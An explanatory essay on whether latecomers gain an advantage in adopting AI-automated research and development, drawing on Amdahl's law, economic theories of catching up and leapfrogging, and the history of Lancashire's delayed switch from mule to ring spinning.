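# Do latecomers gain an advantage in adopting AI-automated research and development?

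## What automated research is and what a latecomer advantage would mean

A latecomer advantage is a benefit that a country or firm gains by entering a field after its rivals. The usual argument is that early entrants have invested money and training in one technology and formed habits around it, so they have reasons to hesitate when a better one appears. A later entrant has less to write off and can adopt the newer technology sooner. Economists and historians have used this reasoning to explain shifts of leadership in textiles, electronics and naval shipbuilding, and have argued over how much it explains.

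The same reasoning can now apply to research. Automated research is research and development in which AI systems do a substantial share of the work, from assisting people to running whole projects. It is already ordinary at the companies that build AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that by November 2026 AI wrote more than 90% of the new code at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The leader in a field is the firm or state with the most advanced capability at a given time. A latecomer is one that entered after the leaders and is still behind them, or that has only just entered. Whether latecomers have an advantage depends first on what AI can do in a research organisation, which varies greatly by task.

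### Tasks and degrees of automation

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automating AI research in July 2025. The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), divides the work between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor runs to keep them from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets. In practice, the same person often does some of both.

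Toner and colleagues also rank the tasks in roughly rising order of difficulty for AI: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, ideation (proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them), and strategy and leadership. Full automation, in which AI systems drive the entire process, requires all four. They warn that little evidence about the harder tasks may appear until shortly before full automation.

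They draw no sharp lines short of full automation, and they count any use of AI that speeds up AI research, including a researcher asking a chatbot for a few lines of code. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, uses a finer scale. Its _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) lists more than sixty research tasks and grades AI's contribution to each from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is an occasional convenience. At 2, it speeds up parts of a task while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

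Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an incident that illustrates level 4. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it had isolated the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two to three days such work would normally take.

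An organisation is rarely at one level in all its work. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report on an open model for mathematics and web search, nine of the developers rated eleven kinds of task in their own work, and the results ranged from the second to the fourth of five levels. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. OpenAI distinguishes a "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, from an automated researcher. It announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had the first and aimed to have the second by March 2028.

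The question about latecomers applies equally outside AI research, to fields such as drugs, materials or batteries, where the work includes steps that researchers cannot simply skip by using better software. In many fields even the best experts learn by trial and error, with each experiment depending on the one before. "Self-driving laboratories", where machines run experiments automatically, have begun to take over some of that work in materials science. Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed about how far skill at AI research would carry over to other fields. Some found it self-evident that a system good enough to do AI research would do well at many other things. Others expected each new field to require its own costly data. Anthropic expects the skills to transfer to the rest of science but still sees limits, since finding out what a drug does over decades of use takes decades.

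### Amdahl's law, compute and open-weight models

When AI speeds up some steps and not others, the slow steps come to dominate. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the size of the effect. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Take a project of 100 days, and suppose that AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, the other 20 remain, and the project takes 28 days. It is about 3.6 times faster, not ten. Better AI would not help much from there. Even if the 80 days shrank to nothing, the project would still take 20, which is five times faster than before.

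By contrast, enlarging the automated share increases the pace more as the share grows. At the same tenfold speed, automating the first tenth of a 100-day project saves 9 days out of 100. Automating the last tenth also saves 9 days, but out of 19, which nearly doubles the pace. Pistillo and colleagues, whose work is mostly on the risks of handing AI research over to AI agents, see this as a source of pressure on companies to automate further, because each remaining human step slows them more as the number of such steps falls. They cite Anthropic's remark that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

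The formula assumes a fixed list of steps, and research may not have one. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on researchers' time. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a Redwood Research post about one of the Claude models, guesses that labour would have to become about five times faster for overall progress to double. The post interprets Anthropic's estimate as implying something nearer forty times. In Amdahl's formula, these speeds correspond to fairly similar shares of the process that depend on researchers' time, about 63% on Redwood's guess and about 51% on Anthropic's. When the share is close to one half, a small change in it makes a very large difference to the speed required.

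Much of the remainder is compute, the computing power needed to train, run and experiment on AI systems. A company's agents might be able to propose a hundred experiments a day when it has only enough chips to run ten. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate by leading AI researchers that a company employing all the world's most brilliant people, but with a hundredth of the compute, would probably make less progress than is being made today. Toner and colleagues expect compute to matter more if automation goes far, because a company with more of it can run more copies of its automated research process, or run them faster.

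A latecomer that cannot afford to train a leading model can still use a good one. The developers of an open-weight model publish its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone can download and run it without paying to train it. Running many copies still takes a lot of compute, however, and the best models may not be available. AI companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, and Toner and colleagues think that heavy automation could widen the gap between those internal models and the open-weight ones.

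### Legacy in a research organisation

Legacy means equipment, software, skills, organisation and income tied to an older technology. The argument for a latecomer advantage treats legacy as a burden, but nearly all of these things can also help a research organisation.

An organisation's codebase, the software it has built up over the years, may make it harder to automate research. Old code may be full of shortcuts that only the people who wrote it understand, and an AI agent can easily go wrong in it. OpenAI's failures on complex inference code are consistent with this, although the work may be hard whatever the age of the code. But AI can also clean up old code. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years. If other organisations can do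 the same, messy old code is becoming less of a handicap. An established codebase may also come with tests and records of past experiments, which a newcomer lacks.

Laboratory equipment is harder to change. A drug company that already owns instruments designed for manual use can keep using them at little extra cost, which makes a robotic laboratory look expensive. A newcomer has to buy equipment anyway and can choose robots from the start. But instruments also produce the data that AI systems learn from, so a company that owns none will probably have to rent time on someone else's.

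Companies usually design review procedures for work done at human speed. When Anthropic's engineers began merging far more code with Claude's help, human code review became a bottleneck. A start-up with five employees may have no such procedure to dismantle, but it also lacks a history of mistakes. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes to its code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Without such a record, a company has less evidence for deciding how far to trust an automated reviewer.

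The evidence on staff skills is also mixed. Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools could slow down experienced open-source programmers. Those tools were from early 2025 and today's are far better, but the more fluent someone is in the old way of working, the more they still give up by changing it. But employees of leading AI companies know the models they build, and Toner and colleagues think this helps them pick tasks that suit the models' strengths and avoid their weaknesses.

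A latecomer would probably want income from existing products more than any other form of legacy, since it pays for chips, instruments and salaries. But that income can also make a company cautious, because managers may keep their best engineers on the product that earns money today or put off a method that would undercut its sales.

### Adopting early, catching up and overtaking

A latecomer advantage can mean any of three things. Early adoption means that latecomers take up the new technology sooner or more fully than leaders do. Catching up means that the gap between them shrinks. Overtaking, which many writers call leapfrogging, means that the latecomer moves ahead of the former leader. Evidence of early adoption is not by itself evidence of catching up or overtaking.

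Suppose two companies develop batteries, and each improves its best battery by 10 points a year on some scale. The leader's best battery scores 100 and the latecomer's scores 90. The latecomer automates its research at once, while the leader waits a year. Both use tools that make the automated work ten times faster. But the latecomer has to queue for shared test equipment, so it can automate only 56% of its work, and by Amdahl's law its pace doubles. The leader has its own test equipment, which robots can run, so when it starts a year later it automates 89% of its work and becomes five times as fast.

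| | Leader | Latecomer | Capability gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 90 | 10 points | 12 months |
| After one year | 110 | 110 | none | none |
| After two years | 160 | 130 | 30 points | about 7 months |
| After three years | 210 | 150 | 60 points | about 14 months |

The latecomer adopted automated research first and drew level with the leader after a year. Two years after that, it was further behind than when it began, both in the capability gap (how much less its batteries can do) and in the time lag (how long ago the leader was where the latecomer is now). The two measures can disagree. At the end of the second year, the capability gap was three times what it had been at the start, but the time lag was shorter. The outcome also depends entirely on the share of work that each company can automate. If those shares had been swapped, the latecomer would have overtaken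 the leader after three months.

If latecomers adopted automated research early, states would have more developers of advanced AI to track. Any arrangement that covers only today's leaders would be weaker if latecomers caught up with or overtook them. Such arrangements are already under discussion. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

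## Why leaders might adopt late: the economic theories

### Borrowing from the leader

The idea of a latecomer advantage began as an idea about countries. In *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915), the American economist Thorstein Veblen compared Germany's rapid rise with Britain's slowdown. Germany had adopted machine industry ready-made, while Britain had developed it over generations and still owned much equipment suited to earlier conditions. Veblen gave the example of British goods wagons, which were too small to be efficient. Railway companies had built their tracks, sidings and terminals around these wagons, so larger ones were of little use until that infrastructure was rebuilt.

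Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, describes a country's equipment as a set of interlocking parts, and expects rebuilding to be hardest where the parts have different owners. A single company can weigh the full cost of rebuilding against the full benefit, but if one company owns the wagons and another the track, each would pay for changes that partly benefit the other. Abramovitz considered it unsettled whether this had slowed Britain down.

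Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, an essay first published in 1952, argued that backwardness itself changes how a country develops. He therefore thought Marx's claim that an advanced country shows a less developed one its own future was half true at best. Lin (2016), in *The Latecomer Advantages and Disadvantages*, summarises the argument as saying that a backward country can borrow from a large backlog of technology and can adopt the latest kind without resistance from users of the old. The backlog should help such a country catch up, and the lack of resistance should help it adopt early.

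Gerschenkron also found that the more backward a country was, the more it relied on special institutions to raise capital for industry. Germany relied on its big banks and Russia on the state. Late AI developers may need similar help to pay for compute.

Abramovitz explains why the backlog should make followers grow faster. Suppose a leader and a follower each replace a ten-year-old machine with the best one on the market. The leader's old machine was the best available when it was bought, so the leader gains ten years of progress. The follower bought a machine that was already twenty years out of date, so it gains thirty. The follower's gains shrink as it modernises and match the leader's once both own the newest machines, so borrowing alone can help the follower catch up but not overtake the leader.

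Abramovitz checked this against productivity estimates for 16 industrial countries from 1870 to 1979. The rank correlation between a country's productivity in 1870 and its productivity growth over the whole period was −0.97, where −1 would mean that the least productive country grew fastest, the next least productive second fastest, and so on. The pattern was much less regular over shorter periods, with correlations of −0.32 for 1870–1890, 0.48 for 1938–1950 and −0.92 for 1950–1979.

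The sample also favours the theory, since it contains only countries that were industrialised by the time of the study and so excludes any that started poor and stayed poor. Lin looks at a much wider group and finds far less catching up. South Korea went from 9% of American income per head in 1950 to 63% in 2008, but few other countries came close to that gain. Throughout the twentieth century, more than 80% of countries had an income per head of half the American level or less.

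Abramovitz explained such failures by arguing that followers can exploit the leader's technology only if they have enough "social capability", meaning education, technical competence, and institutions that can finance and manage large enterprises. But he admitted that nobody knows exactly what social capability is or how to measure it. Without an independent measure, it is too easy to conclude that a country had social capability just because it caught up.

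Social capability can also suit one technology and not the next. Abramovitz asked in 1986 whether American managers trained in mass production would cope with computers as well as people in countries that could make a fresh start. American companies nevertheless went on to lead in software, the internet and AI. Abramovitz also noted that as the gap narrows, followers move ahead in some fields, and the old leader can then borrow from them.

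### What a company must already know

Companies that want to borrow knowledge have a similar problem. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) argues that a firm's absorptive capacity, meaning its ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially, depends largely on what the firm already knows. Its evidence includes an experiment in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who were starting from nothing. A company's own research therefore produces new knowledge and also keeps the company able to understand what others produce.

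Cohen and Levinthal doubt that hiring people or paying consultants is enough to give a firm the ability to absorb outside knowledge. Researchers also need to know things particular to the firm, such as how its processes work and who can help with which problem, and they learn these only by working there.

A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. With nobody working in the field, the firm's managers miss signs that it is becoming important, and by the time they notice, the missed years have made entry more expensive. Lockout most obviously hurts latecomers, but it can also hurt leaders if the new technology draws on a field they have neglected. When electronics replaced electromechanical parts in calculators, several manufacturers left the industry. Long practice can make this worse, because people who keep improving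 at one activity may lose the varied knowledge that would help them understand a new one.

AI may reduce how much a latecomer has to know. Cohen and Levinthal point out that if anyone could use outside knowledge without special expertise, a firm's own research would add nothing to its absorptive capacity. An agent that can read a paper and reproduce the experiment brings a field somewhat closer to that condition. This should help latecomers more than leaders, who already employ people who can reproduce experiments. But someone still has to decide which papers are worth reproducing, and the Georgetown workshop's report put such decisions among the hardest to automate.

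### How a follower overtakes: the Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon model

Borrowing and absorptive capacity give little reason to expect a follower to overtake the leader. In *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993) try to explain how this could happen and why sensible businesses in the leading country might allow it.

Brezis and colleagues imagine two countries, Britain and America, with equal numbers of workers. Labour is the only input, and workers produce either food or manufactures. A worker grows the same amount of food in either country. In manufactures, output per worker rises with experience, meaning how much the country has already made by a given method, though the improvements get smaller over time. All firms in a country share this experience, and none of it crosses the border. They justify this assumption by arguing that much practical knowledge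 is hard to write down and passes mainly through personal contact.

At the start, Britain has long experience and makes all the manufactures, and America grows all the food. Suppose people everywhere spend 60% of their income on manufactures and 40% on food. British workers then earn 60% of the world's income and American workers earn 40%. Since the two countries have the same number of workers, the British wage is 1.5 times the American wage (60/40). In general, if μ is the share of spending on manufactures, the ratio of the British wage to the American wage is μ/(1 − μ).

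While the technology stays the same, Britain's lead grows because British workers gain experience every year and American workers, who make no manufactured goods, gain none. The wage ratio stays at 1.5 because the extra productivity makes manufactured goods cheaper for everyone.

Now someone invents a new manufacturing method that neither country has experience with. A British worker makes 10 units a day by the old method. The daily wage is 1 in America and 1.5 in Britain. The table shows the labour cost per unit for three possible starting yields of the new method.

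| Units per worker per day, new method | Britain, old method | Britain, new method | America, new method | Who switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0.167 | Nobody |
| 8 | 0.150 | 0.188 | 0.125 | America only |
| 12 | 0.150 | 0.125 | 0.083 | Both |

If the new method yields 8, a British firm that switched to it would raise its costs by a quarter. An American firm using the new method can still undercut British firms because its lower wages more than offset its workers' lower output. In general, an American firm can profitably enter if the new method's yield divided by the old one's is greater than (1 − μ)/μ, which here is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. A yield of 8 is high enough, since 8/10 is 0.8, but a yield of 6 is not.

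At 12, the new method is better even for the British, so they adopt it too. Both countries then start without experience in it. Britain loses its old lead, but once wages have adjusted, America has no particular advantage. A method that is obviously better from the first day may therefore end one country's lead without giving another country the lead.

If the yield is 8, the British wage immediately falls from 1.5 to 1.25 times the American wage (10/8). A tenth of American workers leave farming for manufacturing and start to gain experience. Brezis and colleagues assume that these workers improve quickly, as beginners do, while the British have almost nothing left to gain from the old method. Once American workers make more than 10 units a day, America overtakes Britain and moves entirely into manufacturing. If they reach 15 while the British are still at 10, Britain ends up growing only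 food. Another new method could then reverse the roles again.

On these numbers, by the time the Americans match Britain at 10 units, a British worker's wage buys about 15% less than it did before the new method appeared.

In the model, British owners have no reason to accept higher costs for a few years, even if they see this coming, because all British firms share whatever any of them learns. If an owner expects every other British firm to switch at once, the most profitable course is to keep using the cheaper old method while the others practise, and to switch when their experience has made the new one cheaper. Every owner reasons the same way, so nobody switches and the country falls behind, even though each owner's decision is sensible. Brezis and colleagues note that a well-informed government might do better by paying firms to adopt the new method early.

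They list four conditions that must hold for overtaking of this kind:

1. The gap in wage costs between the leading country and its challengers is large.
2. The new method looks unproductive at first to people experienced in the old one.
3. Experience with the old method is of little use with the new one.
4. The new method eventually allows much greater productivity than the old.

The new method's starting yield must be low enough to put off the leader but high enough for the follower, which in the example means between 6.7 and 10. This range narrows as the wage gap shrinks. If people spent only 55% of their income on manufactures, the wage ratio would be about 1.2 and the range would be 8.2 to 10. If wages were equal, no starting yield would meet both conditions.

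Brezis and colleagues illustrate their theory with the Dutch, who led Europe in shipping, banking and trade in the eighteenth century but showed little interest in cotton spinning. Dutch income per head was about one and a half times Britain's in 1700 but had fallen below it by 1820. These figures are consistent with the theory, but they don't prove that high wages kept Dutch merchants out of cotton. The paper describes a mechanism that could work but doesn't establish how often it has.

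### Rivalry between firms

Economists had already studied a similar question about firms, namely whether an established monopolist has less reason to innovate than a newcomer. Brezis and colleagues describe two papers with opposite answers. Gilbert and Newbery (1982) concluded that the monopolist would innovate first. Reinganum (1983) showed that uncertainty can reverse this result.

Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year from its product and would earn 120 if it also owned an improved version. If a newcomer invented the improved version instead, the two firms would compete on price and earn less in total, perhaps 40 for the monopolist and 50 for the newcomer. Inventing it first is worth 80 a year to the monopolist, the difference between 120 and 40, but only 50 to the newcomer. If the firm that spends more is certain to win, the monopolist will outspend its rival.

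In reality nobody knows when research will succeed. Suppose the new product would completely replace the old one and earn its inventor 120 a year. A newcomer that succeeds a year sooner gains 120, while a monopolist that does the same gains only 20, because it loses the 100 it was earning from the old product. Economists call this the replacement effect. The monopolist would still like to beat the newcomer, but spending more no longer guarantees that it will. It may reasonably do less research and keep collecting the old income, even though it knows that income will end.

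A leader may also lose because it hears about a rival's progress too late to react, an idea Brezis and colleagues credit to Fudenberg and others (1983). This could matter among AI developers, who can keep their best models and methods to themselves for months.

How much the replacement effect discourages a company from automating its research depends largely on what the company sells. The effect concerns products, and automated research is a way of making them. An AI developer that automates its research still sells the same subscriptions, so it has little income to lose. A contract laboratory that bills clients for its scientists' hours has much more to lose, because automation would reduce those hours. A drug company is probably closer to the AI developer, because it is paid for its medicines however its researchers found them.

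### Do the conditions hold for automated research?

The national model depends on firms sharing what they learn, but leading AI companies keep most of their code, training methods and records of failed experiments private. Suppose a British firm's workers each make 10 units a day by the old method and 8 by the new, and a year's practice would raise the 8 to 15. If the firm could keep that experience to itself, it would lose 2 units per worker per day for a year and then gain 5 for as long as the method lasted, so a patient owner would switch at once. In the model, leaders fail to adopt largely because they cannot keep what they learn to themselves, so leading AI companies should be less likely to delay for this reason.

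Some knowledge does get out through researchers who change jobs, published papers, and open-weight models, which carry part of what their developers learned. But these spillovers cross borders, and the model also excludes cross-border spillovers. They can help the leader as well as the follower, since a leader can let others make the early mistakes and then copy what worked.

A more basic problem is how the theory treats wages. Labour is the only input in the model of Brezis and colleagues, so the model cannot represent a method that replaces workers with machines. Economic historians have often argued that high wages encourage the adoption of such methods. H. J. Habakkuk, in *American and British Technology in the Nineteenth Century* (1962), argued that scarce and expensive labour led American manufacturers to mechanise sooner than the British. Robert Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution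 in Global Perspective* (2009), similarly argued that high wages and cheap coal in Britain made it profitable to use machines that would have been unprofitable elsewhere.

Automated research looks like a labour-saving technology of this kind. Suppose an AI system can do a week of a researcher's work for $1,000 of compute, and compute costs the same everywhere. A company that pays its researchers $5,000 a week would save money by using the system, but a company in a poorer country that pays $900 would not. In the model, the wage gap brings the follower into the market, but here it would make the leader adopt first.

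Some indirect evidence suggests that low wages can draw latecomers towards labour-intensive work. Saul (1979), writing on British and German industrialisation, describes how Prussian manufacturers bought cheap British yarn and concentrated on weaving it, because labour was a larger part of the cost of weaving and Britain's technical lead was smaller there. A latecomer with inexpensive researchers might similarly use a leader's existing model and employ people to adapt it. That could be profitable, but it would not be early adoption of automated research.

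Wages do little to explain why a leading laboratory would adopt later than a start-up in the same city, since both hire from the same pool of people. Brezis and colleagues suggest that high rents and congestion could take the place of wages when one region competes with another. But the large cost in AI research is compute, and leaders that buy it in enormous quantities are unlikely to pay more than newcomers.

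One condition is that the new method looks worse to experienced people. That was closer to true in early 2025, when AI tools could still slow down skilled programmers, than it is now, when AI writes most of Anthropic's code. Automated software research now resembles the last row of the table, where both countries switch. Automated laboratory research may still resemble the middle row, at least for companies that own good manual instruments and have staff who use them well.

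Old experience is also more useful with the new technology than the theory assumes. A researcher who has spent years deciding which experiments to run can use that judgement to direct AI agents. A specialist in manual laboratory technique might lose more, although that knowledge could still help in programming a robot to do the same work. Of the four conditions, the easiest to accept is that the new technology eventually becomes much more productive, although Amdahl's law limits the gain when part of the work stays slow.

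Yu, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Paradigm reconstruction and China's experience of the latecomer advantage*, reach a partly similar conclusion about countries. They argue that the traditional latecomer advantage is eroding as growth comes to depend on data, algorithms and computing power, and as states compete over AI. They base part of this argument on the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, an American law that subsidises domestic chip production. They think latecomers can no longer rely on passively receiving technology from abroad, but can still leap ahead through "asymmetric" strategies: developing critical technologies of their own, helping to set technical standards, and competing on a different track from the leaders.

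Their main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. DeepSeek shows a latecomer innovating under pressure, but it is weaker evidence that the old advantage has gone, because it also built on methods that other developers had published. The claim that the advantage has eroded seems stronger for chips, which a government can stop companies from exporting, than for open-weight models. The claim is also about catching up and overtaking, and latecomers could lose ground on both and still adopt automated research early.

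### Questions for the cases

Other theories explain changes of leadership by different means: windows of opportunity that open when technology or markets shift, Jeffrey Ding's account of how widely a technology spreads through an economy, or Michael Horowitz's account of the money and reorganisation that a new weapon demands. Cases can help to choose between all these explanations, but only with fairly specific information about each one:

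- Who adopted the new technology first, and did the latecomer then catch up or overtake?
- When the leader's managers held back, was the new method really worse for them at the prices they faced, or did they misjudge it?
- Did the technology save labour, and if so, who paid the higher wages?
- How much of the leader's equipment, skill and organisation was still useful afterwards?
- Did firms keep what they learned, or did it spread to their neighbours and rivals?
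- What did the latecomer borrow, who paid for the rest, and what did its people already know?
- How much income would the leader have lost by switching?

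## British cotton mills and ring spinning, 1880–1914

In 1880 Lancashire, in north-west England, was the centre of the world's largest cotton industry. Over the next three decades, American and Japanese mills turned to a newer machine for spinning yarn, while Lancashire mills kept buying the older one. Lancashire's industry collapsed after the First World War, and it became a standard example of a leader held back by its past. Economic historians have argued about the case for more than fifty years, using unusually detailed cost figures, so it is a good test of whether a leader that adopted late made a mistake.

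### The mule and the ring

The mule and the ring frame both draw out loose strands of cotton and twist them into yarn. The mule, which Samuel Crompton invented in 1779, carries its spindles on a moving carriage. As the carriage moves away from the rollers that feed out the cotton, the spindles twist it. After about five feet the spinning stops, and the machine winds up the yarn while the carriage returns.

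On a ring frame, an American invention of 1831, the spindles stay in one place. The yarn runs through a small wire loop that travels round a ring at the base of each spindle, slightly more slowly than the spindle turns. This lets the machine twist and wind the yarn at the same time, without stopping. Sandberg (1974) notes in *Lancashire in Decline* that the industry counted one ring spindle as one and a third mule spindles.

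Mules needed strong, skilled men, who had to mend broken threads while the carriage was moving. Rings took less skill, and women could run them for lower wages. But rings strained the cotton more, so they needed longer, more expensive fibres to make the same yarn, a particular drawback for fine yarn. Spinners measured fineness by the "count", the number of 840-yard lengths in a pound of yarn. In Britain, yarn up to a count of 40 was coarse, and mills rarely used rings for anything finer.

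*Industrial Organization and Technological Change* (Lazonick 1983) reports that ring spindles made up 87% of all spindles in the United States in 1913, but only 19% in Britain. The share was about half in Germany and France, and Japan had switched almost entirely to rings. Japan was a latecomer with low wages, but the United States, where wages were high, already had more ring spindles than mule spindles in 1870.

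### The case against Lancashire's organisation

Older histories often blamed the conservatism of British mill owners. In *Factor Costs and the Diffusion of Ring Spinning in Britain*, Lazonick (1981) accepted that managers had chosen sensibly given the costs they faced, but thought they should have changed how the industry was organised, because that organisation caused some of those costs.

Most Lancashire firms either spun or wove. Spinning was strongest in southern towns such as Oldham, and weaving in northern ones such as Blackburn and Burnley. Mule yarn came without a bobbin, while ring yarn came on a wooden bobbin that weighed twice as much as the yarn. For each ton of ring yarn delivered, the spinner paid to move three tons to the weaver and two tons of empty bobbins back, a total of five tons compared with one for mule yarn. American mills usually avoided this cost because they spun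 and wove on one site.

Abramovitz saw the same problem in Britain's railways, where one company owned the wagons and another the track. Lazonick estimated that rings saved less than 25% more in labour costs than they added in transport costs, and the risk of losing bobbins could cancel that gain. Automatic looms made the division between spinning and weaving firms a bigger problem, because they needed the stronger yarn that rings produced. A firm that both spun and wove could change the two machines together. In 1914 automatic looms made up 40% of American looms but less than 2% of British ones.

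### What a mill could save by switching

Lazonick was answering Sandberg's 1969 article *American Rings and English Mules*, which Sandberg later expanded in his book. The article examines whether firms buying new spindles chose the cheaper kind. Sandberg took wages from a 1912 study of the American industry and cotton prices from New Orleans in April 1913. Spinners' wages for a hundred mule spindles were $1.65 a week in Britain and $2.15 in the United States. For rings with the same output, they were about 50 cents in both countries, so rings saved American mills more in wages.

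A mill had to weigh this saving against the higher price of longer fibres. For 40-count warp yarn (the lengthwise threads in cloth), a ring needed fibres of about 1.2 inches and a mule about 1.1. This difference added roughly 2 cents a pound to the cost of the cotton. The table shows the result for warp yarn, in American cents per pound.

| | Labour and capital saved by rings | Extra cost of cotton | Net gain from rings |
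|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, count 40 | 1.6 | about 2 | −0.4 |
| United States, count 40 | 2.4 | about 2 | 0.4 |
| Britain, count 80 | 1.8 | about 2 | −0.2 |
| United States, count 80 | 3.0 | about 2 | 1.0 |

Below a count of about 28, rings didn't need more expensive cotton, so they were the better purchase in Britain too. The margins in the table are small, and the price of longer fibres varied by more than half a cent from one count to the next. But the same method roughly predicts what buyers did in both countries, so it is more convincing than a calculation that fits only Britain.

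A mill that already owned mules had a harder decision, because it could keep using them at no further capital cost. Sandberg calculates the return on switching to rings for very coarse yarn (count 10), where rings had their greatest advantage. A new ring spindle cost $1.80 and saved about 64 cents a year in wages. After putting aside 18 cents a year for wear and obsolescence, the mill gained 46 cents, a return of about 26%.

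To replace mules with ring frames, a mill also had to close for perhaps four months, keep paying some of its staff, alter the building, buy more preparatory machinery and write off spare parts. Sandberg put these costs at a further $1.82 per spindle, which cut the return on the investment to roughly 12%. The return fell to about 8% if the mill ran at three-quarters of its capacity, and Lancashire firms often agreed to work short time when demand was weak. Leading spinning firms were then paying 5% on deposits and about 6% on preferred shares, so an owner who kept a working mule might have given up very little.

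Sandberg calls his estimate of the extra costs, which halve the return, an educated guess, and this weakens the calculation. An owner who expected to run at full capacity could have borrowed at 6% and earned 12%. Sandberg concedes that mill owners may have been too cautious, but calculates that a wage cut of a few per cent in spinning would have made up for the loss.

American owners scrapped working mules much more readily than British owners did, although by Sandberg's figures their return was about the same. One likely reason, which had little to do with the merits of the machines, is that they wanted to be rid of the mule spinners' unions. After a strike in 1898, the treasurer of the Pepperell company in Maine planned to replace all its mules.

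### Which mills chose rings

Saxonhouse and Wright (1984), in *New Evidence on the Stubborn English Mule and the Cotton Industry, 1878-1920*, examined the records of six textile machinery makers. The records confirmed that Lancashire had kept buying mules in enormous numbers, but raised problems for both explanations. Japan chose rings although most of its spinners were separate from its weavers, while Russia and Canada kept buying many mules although they had combined mills. Lancashire's spinners could also have bought ring frames that wound yarn onto light paper tubes, but hardly any did, which suggests that bobbin weight was not their main concern. Lazonick (1987), in *Stubborn Mules*, replied that the tubes did not solve the problem of coordinating rings with automatic looms. They also helped only with warp, not with weft (the crosswise threads).

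Sandberg's explanation also failed to fit India and Russia, where mills bought both machines but did not reserve mules for finer yarn. Saxonhouse and Wright suggested that the mule's real advantage was that it could make good yarn from poor cotton. Leunig later tested this idea on cotton prices in *Can Profitable Arbitrage Opportunities in the Raw Cotton Market* and found that Lancashire could have saved only a little by switching between types of cotton.

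The most useful evidence on transport comes from Leunig (2001), in *New Answers to Old Questions*. A spinner with weavers next door can avoid the cost of moving bobbins without owning looms. In Blackburn, eight mills that only spun had an average of 28 weaving mills within half a mile. Leunig used a 1906 government survey, with returns from 967 cotton firms, to estimate how much yarn each district spun and how much it could weave.

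| Type of firm | Share of coarse yarn woven in Lancashire | Rings as a share of coarse spindles bought, 1880–1906 |
|---|---|---|
| Spins and weaves | 36% | 75% |
| Only spins, weavers nearby | 33% | 71% |
| Only spins, few weavers nearby | 31% | 18% |

The 71% figure covers every firm in the districts concerned, and combined firms owned about half of the coarse spindles there. If those firms chose rings as often as combined firms elsewhere, the separate spinners must have chosen rings about two-thirds of the time. That is still far above the 18% in Oldham, where mills spun about 23 times as much yarn as local weavers could use.

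Lazonick was therefore right that transport costs discouraged some spinners from adopting rings, but Leunig calculates that removing the extra cost of transporting ring yarn would have reduced the number of mules by only 8%. Customer demand mattered more. About 44% of Lancashire's yarn was finer than count 40, compared with 8% of American yarn, and Lancashire exported a good deal of yarn, for which the mule's light packages were an advantage. But the mule probably also influenced demand. Lancashire may have won so many orders for fine yarn partly because its mule spinners were so skilled. In that case, its existing mules and skills slowed the adoption of rings but also earned it money.

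If old equipment was the main obstacle, new firms should have adopted rings faster than established ones. Ciliberto (2010), in *Were British Cotton Entrepreneurs Technologically Backward?*, tested this using trade directories that listed Lancashire's cotton firms between 1885 and 1910. By 1910, 330 firms had adopted rings, about a third of all those that spun, and only 24% of the adopters were new firms. This share doesn't show whether new firms adopted rings at a lower rate than established ones, but it gives little sign that they rushed to do so. Firms that only spun adopted rings first, making up 23 of the 25 adopters in 1890, which is some evidence against Lazonick's argument that the separation of spinning from weaving held back rings. Firms that both spun and wove caught up after 1902, when the automatic loom reached Britain.

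Old equipment explains Oldham's case even less well. Oldham's spinning capacity grew by nearly two-thirds between 1880 and 1906, and most of the new spindles were mules. A new mill there had no old machines to write off, but it had the same distant weavers and supply of skilled men as its neighbours. The legacy that mattered belonged to the district, so newcomers inherited it in Oldham but not in Japan.

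### Rational delay and harmful delay

A firm's delay in switching methods is rational if the old method still costs it less, given the prices it faces and what it already owns. Such a delay can still be harmful if it leaves the firm or its industry poorer than switching would have. In Lazonick's account, each spinning firm chose correctly and the industry still lost, much like the British firms in the model of Brezis and colleagues.

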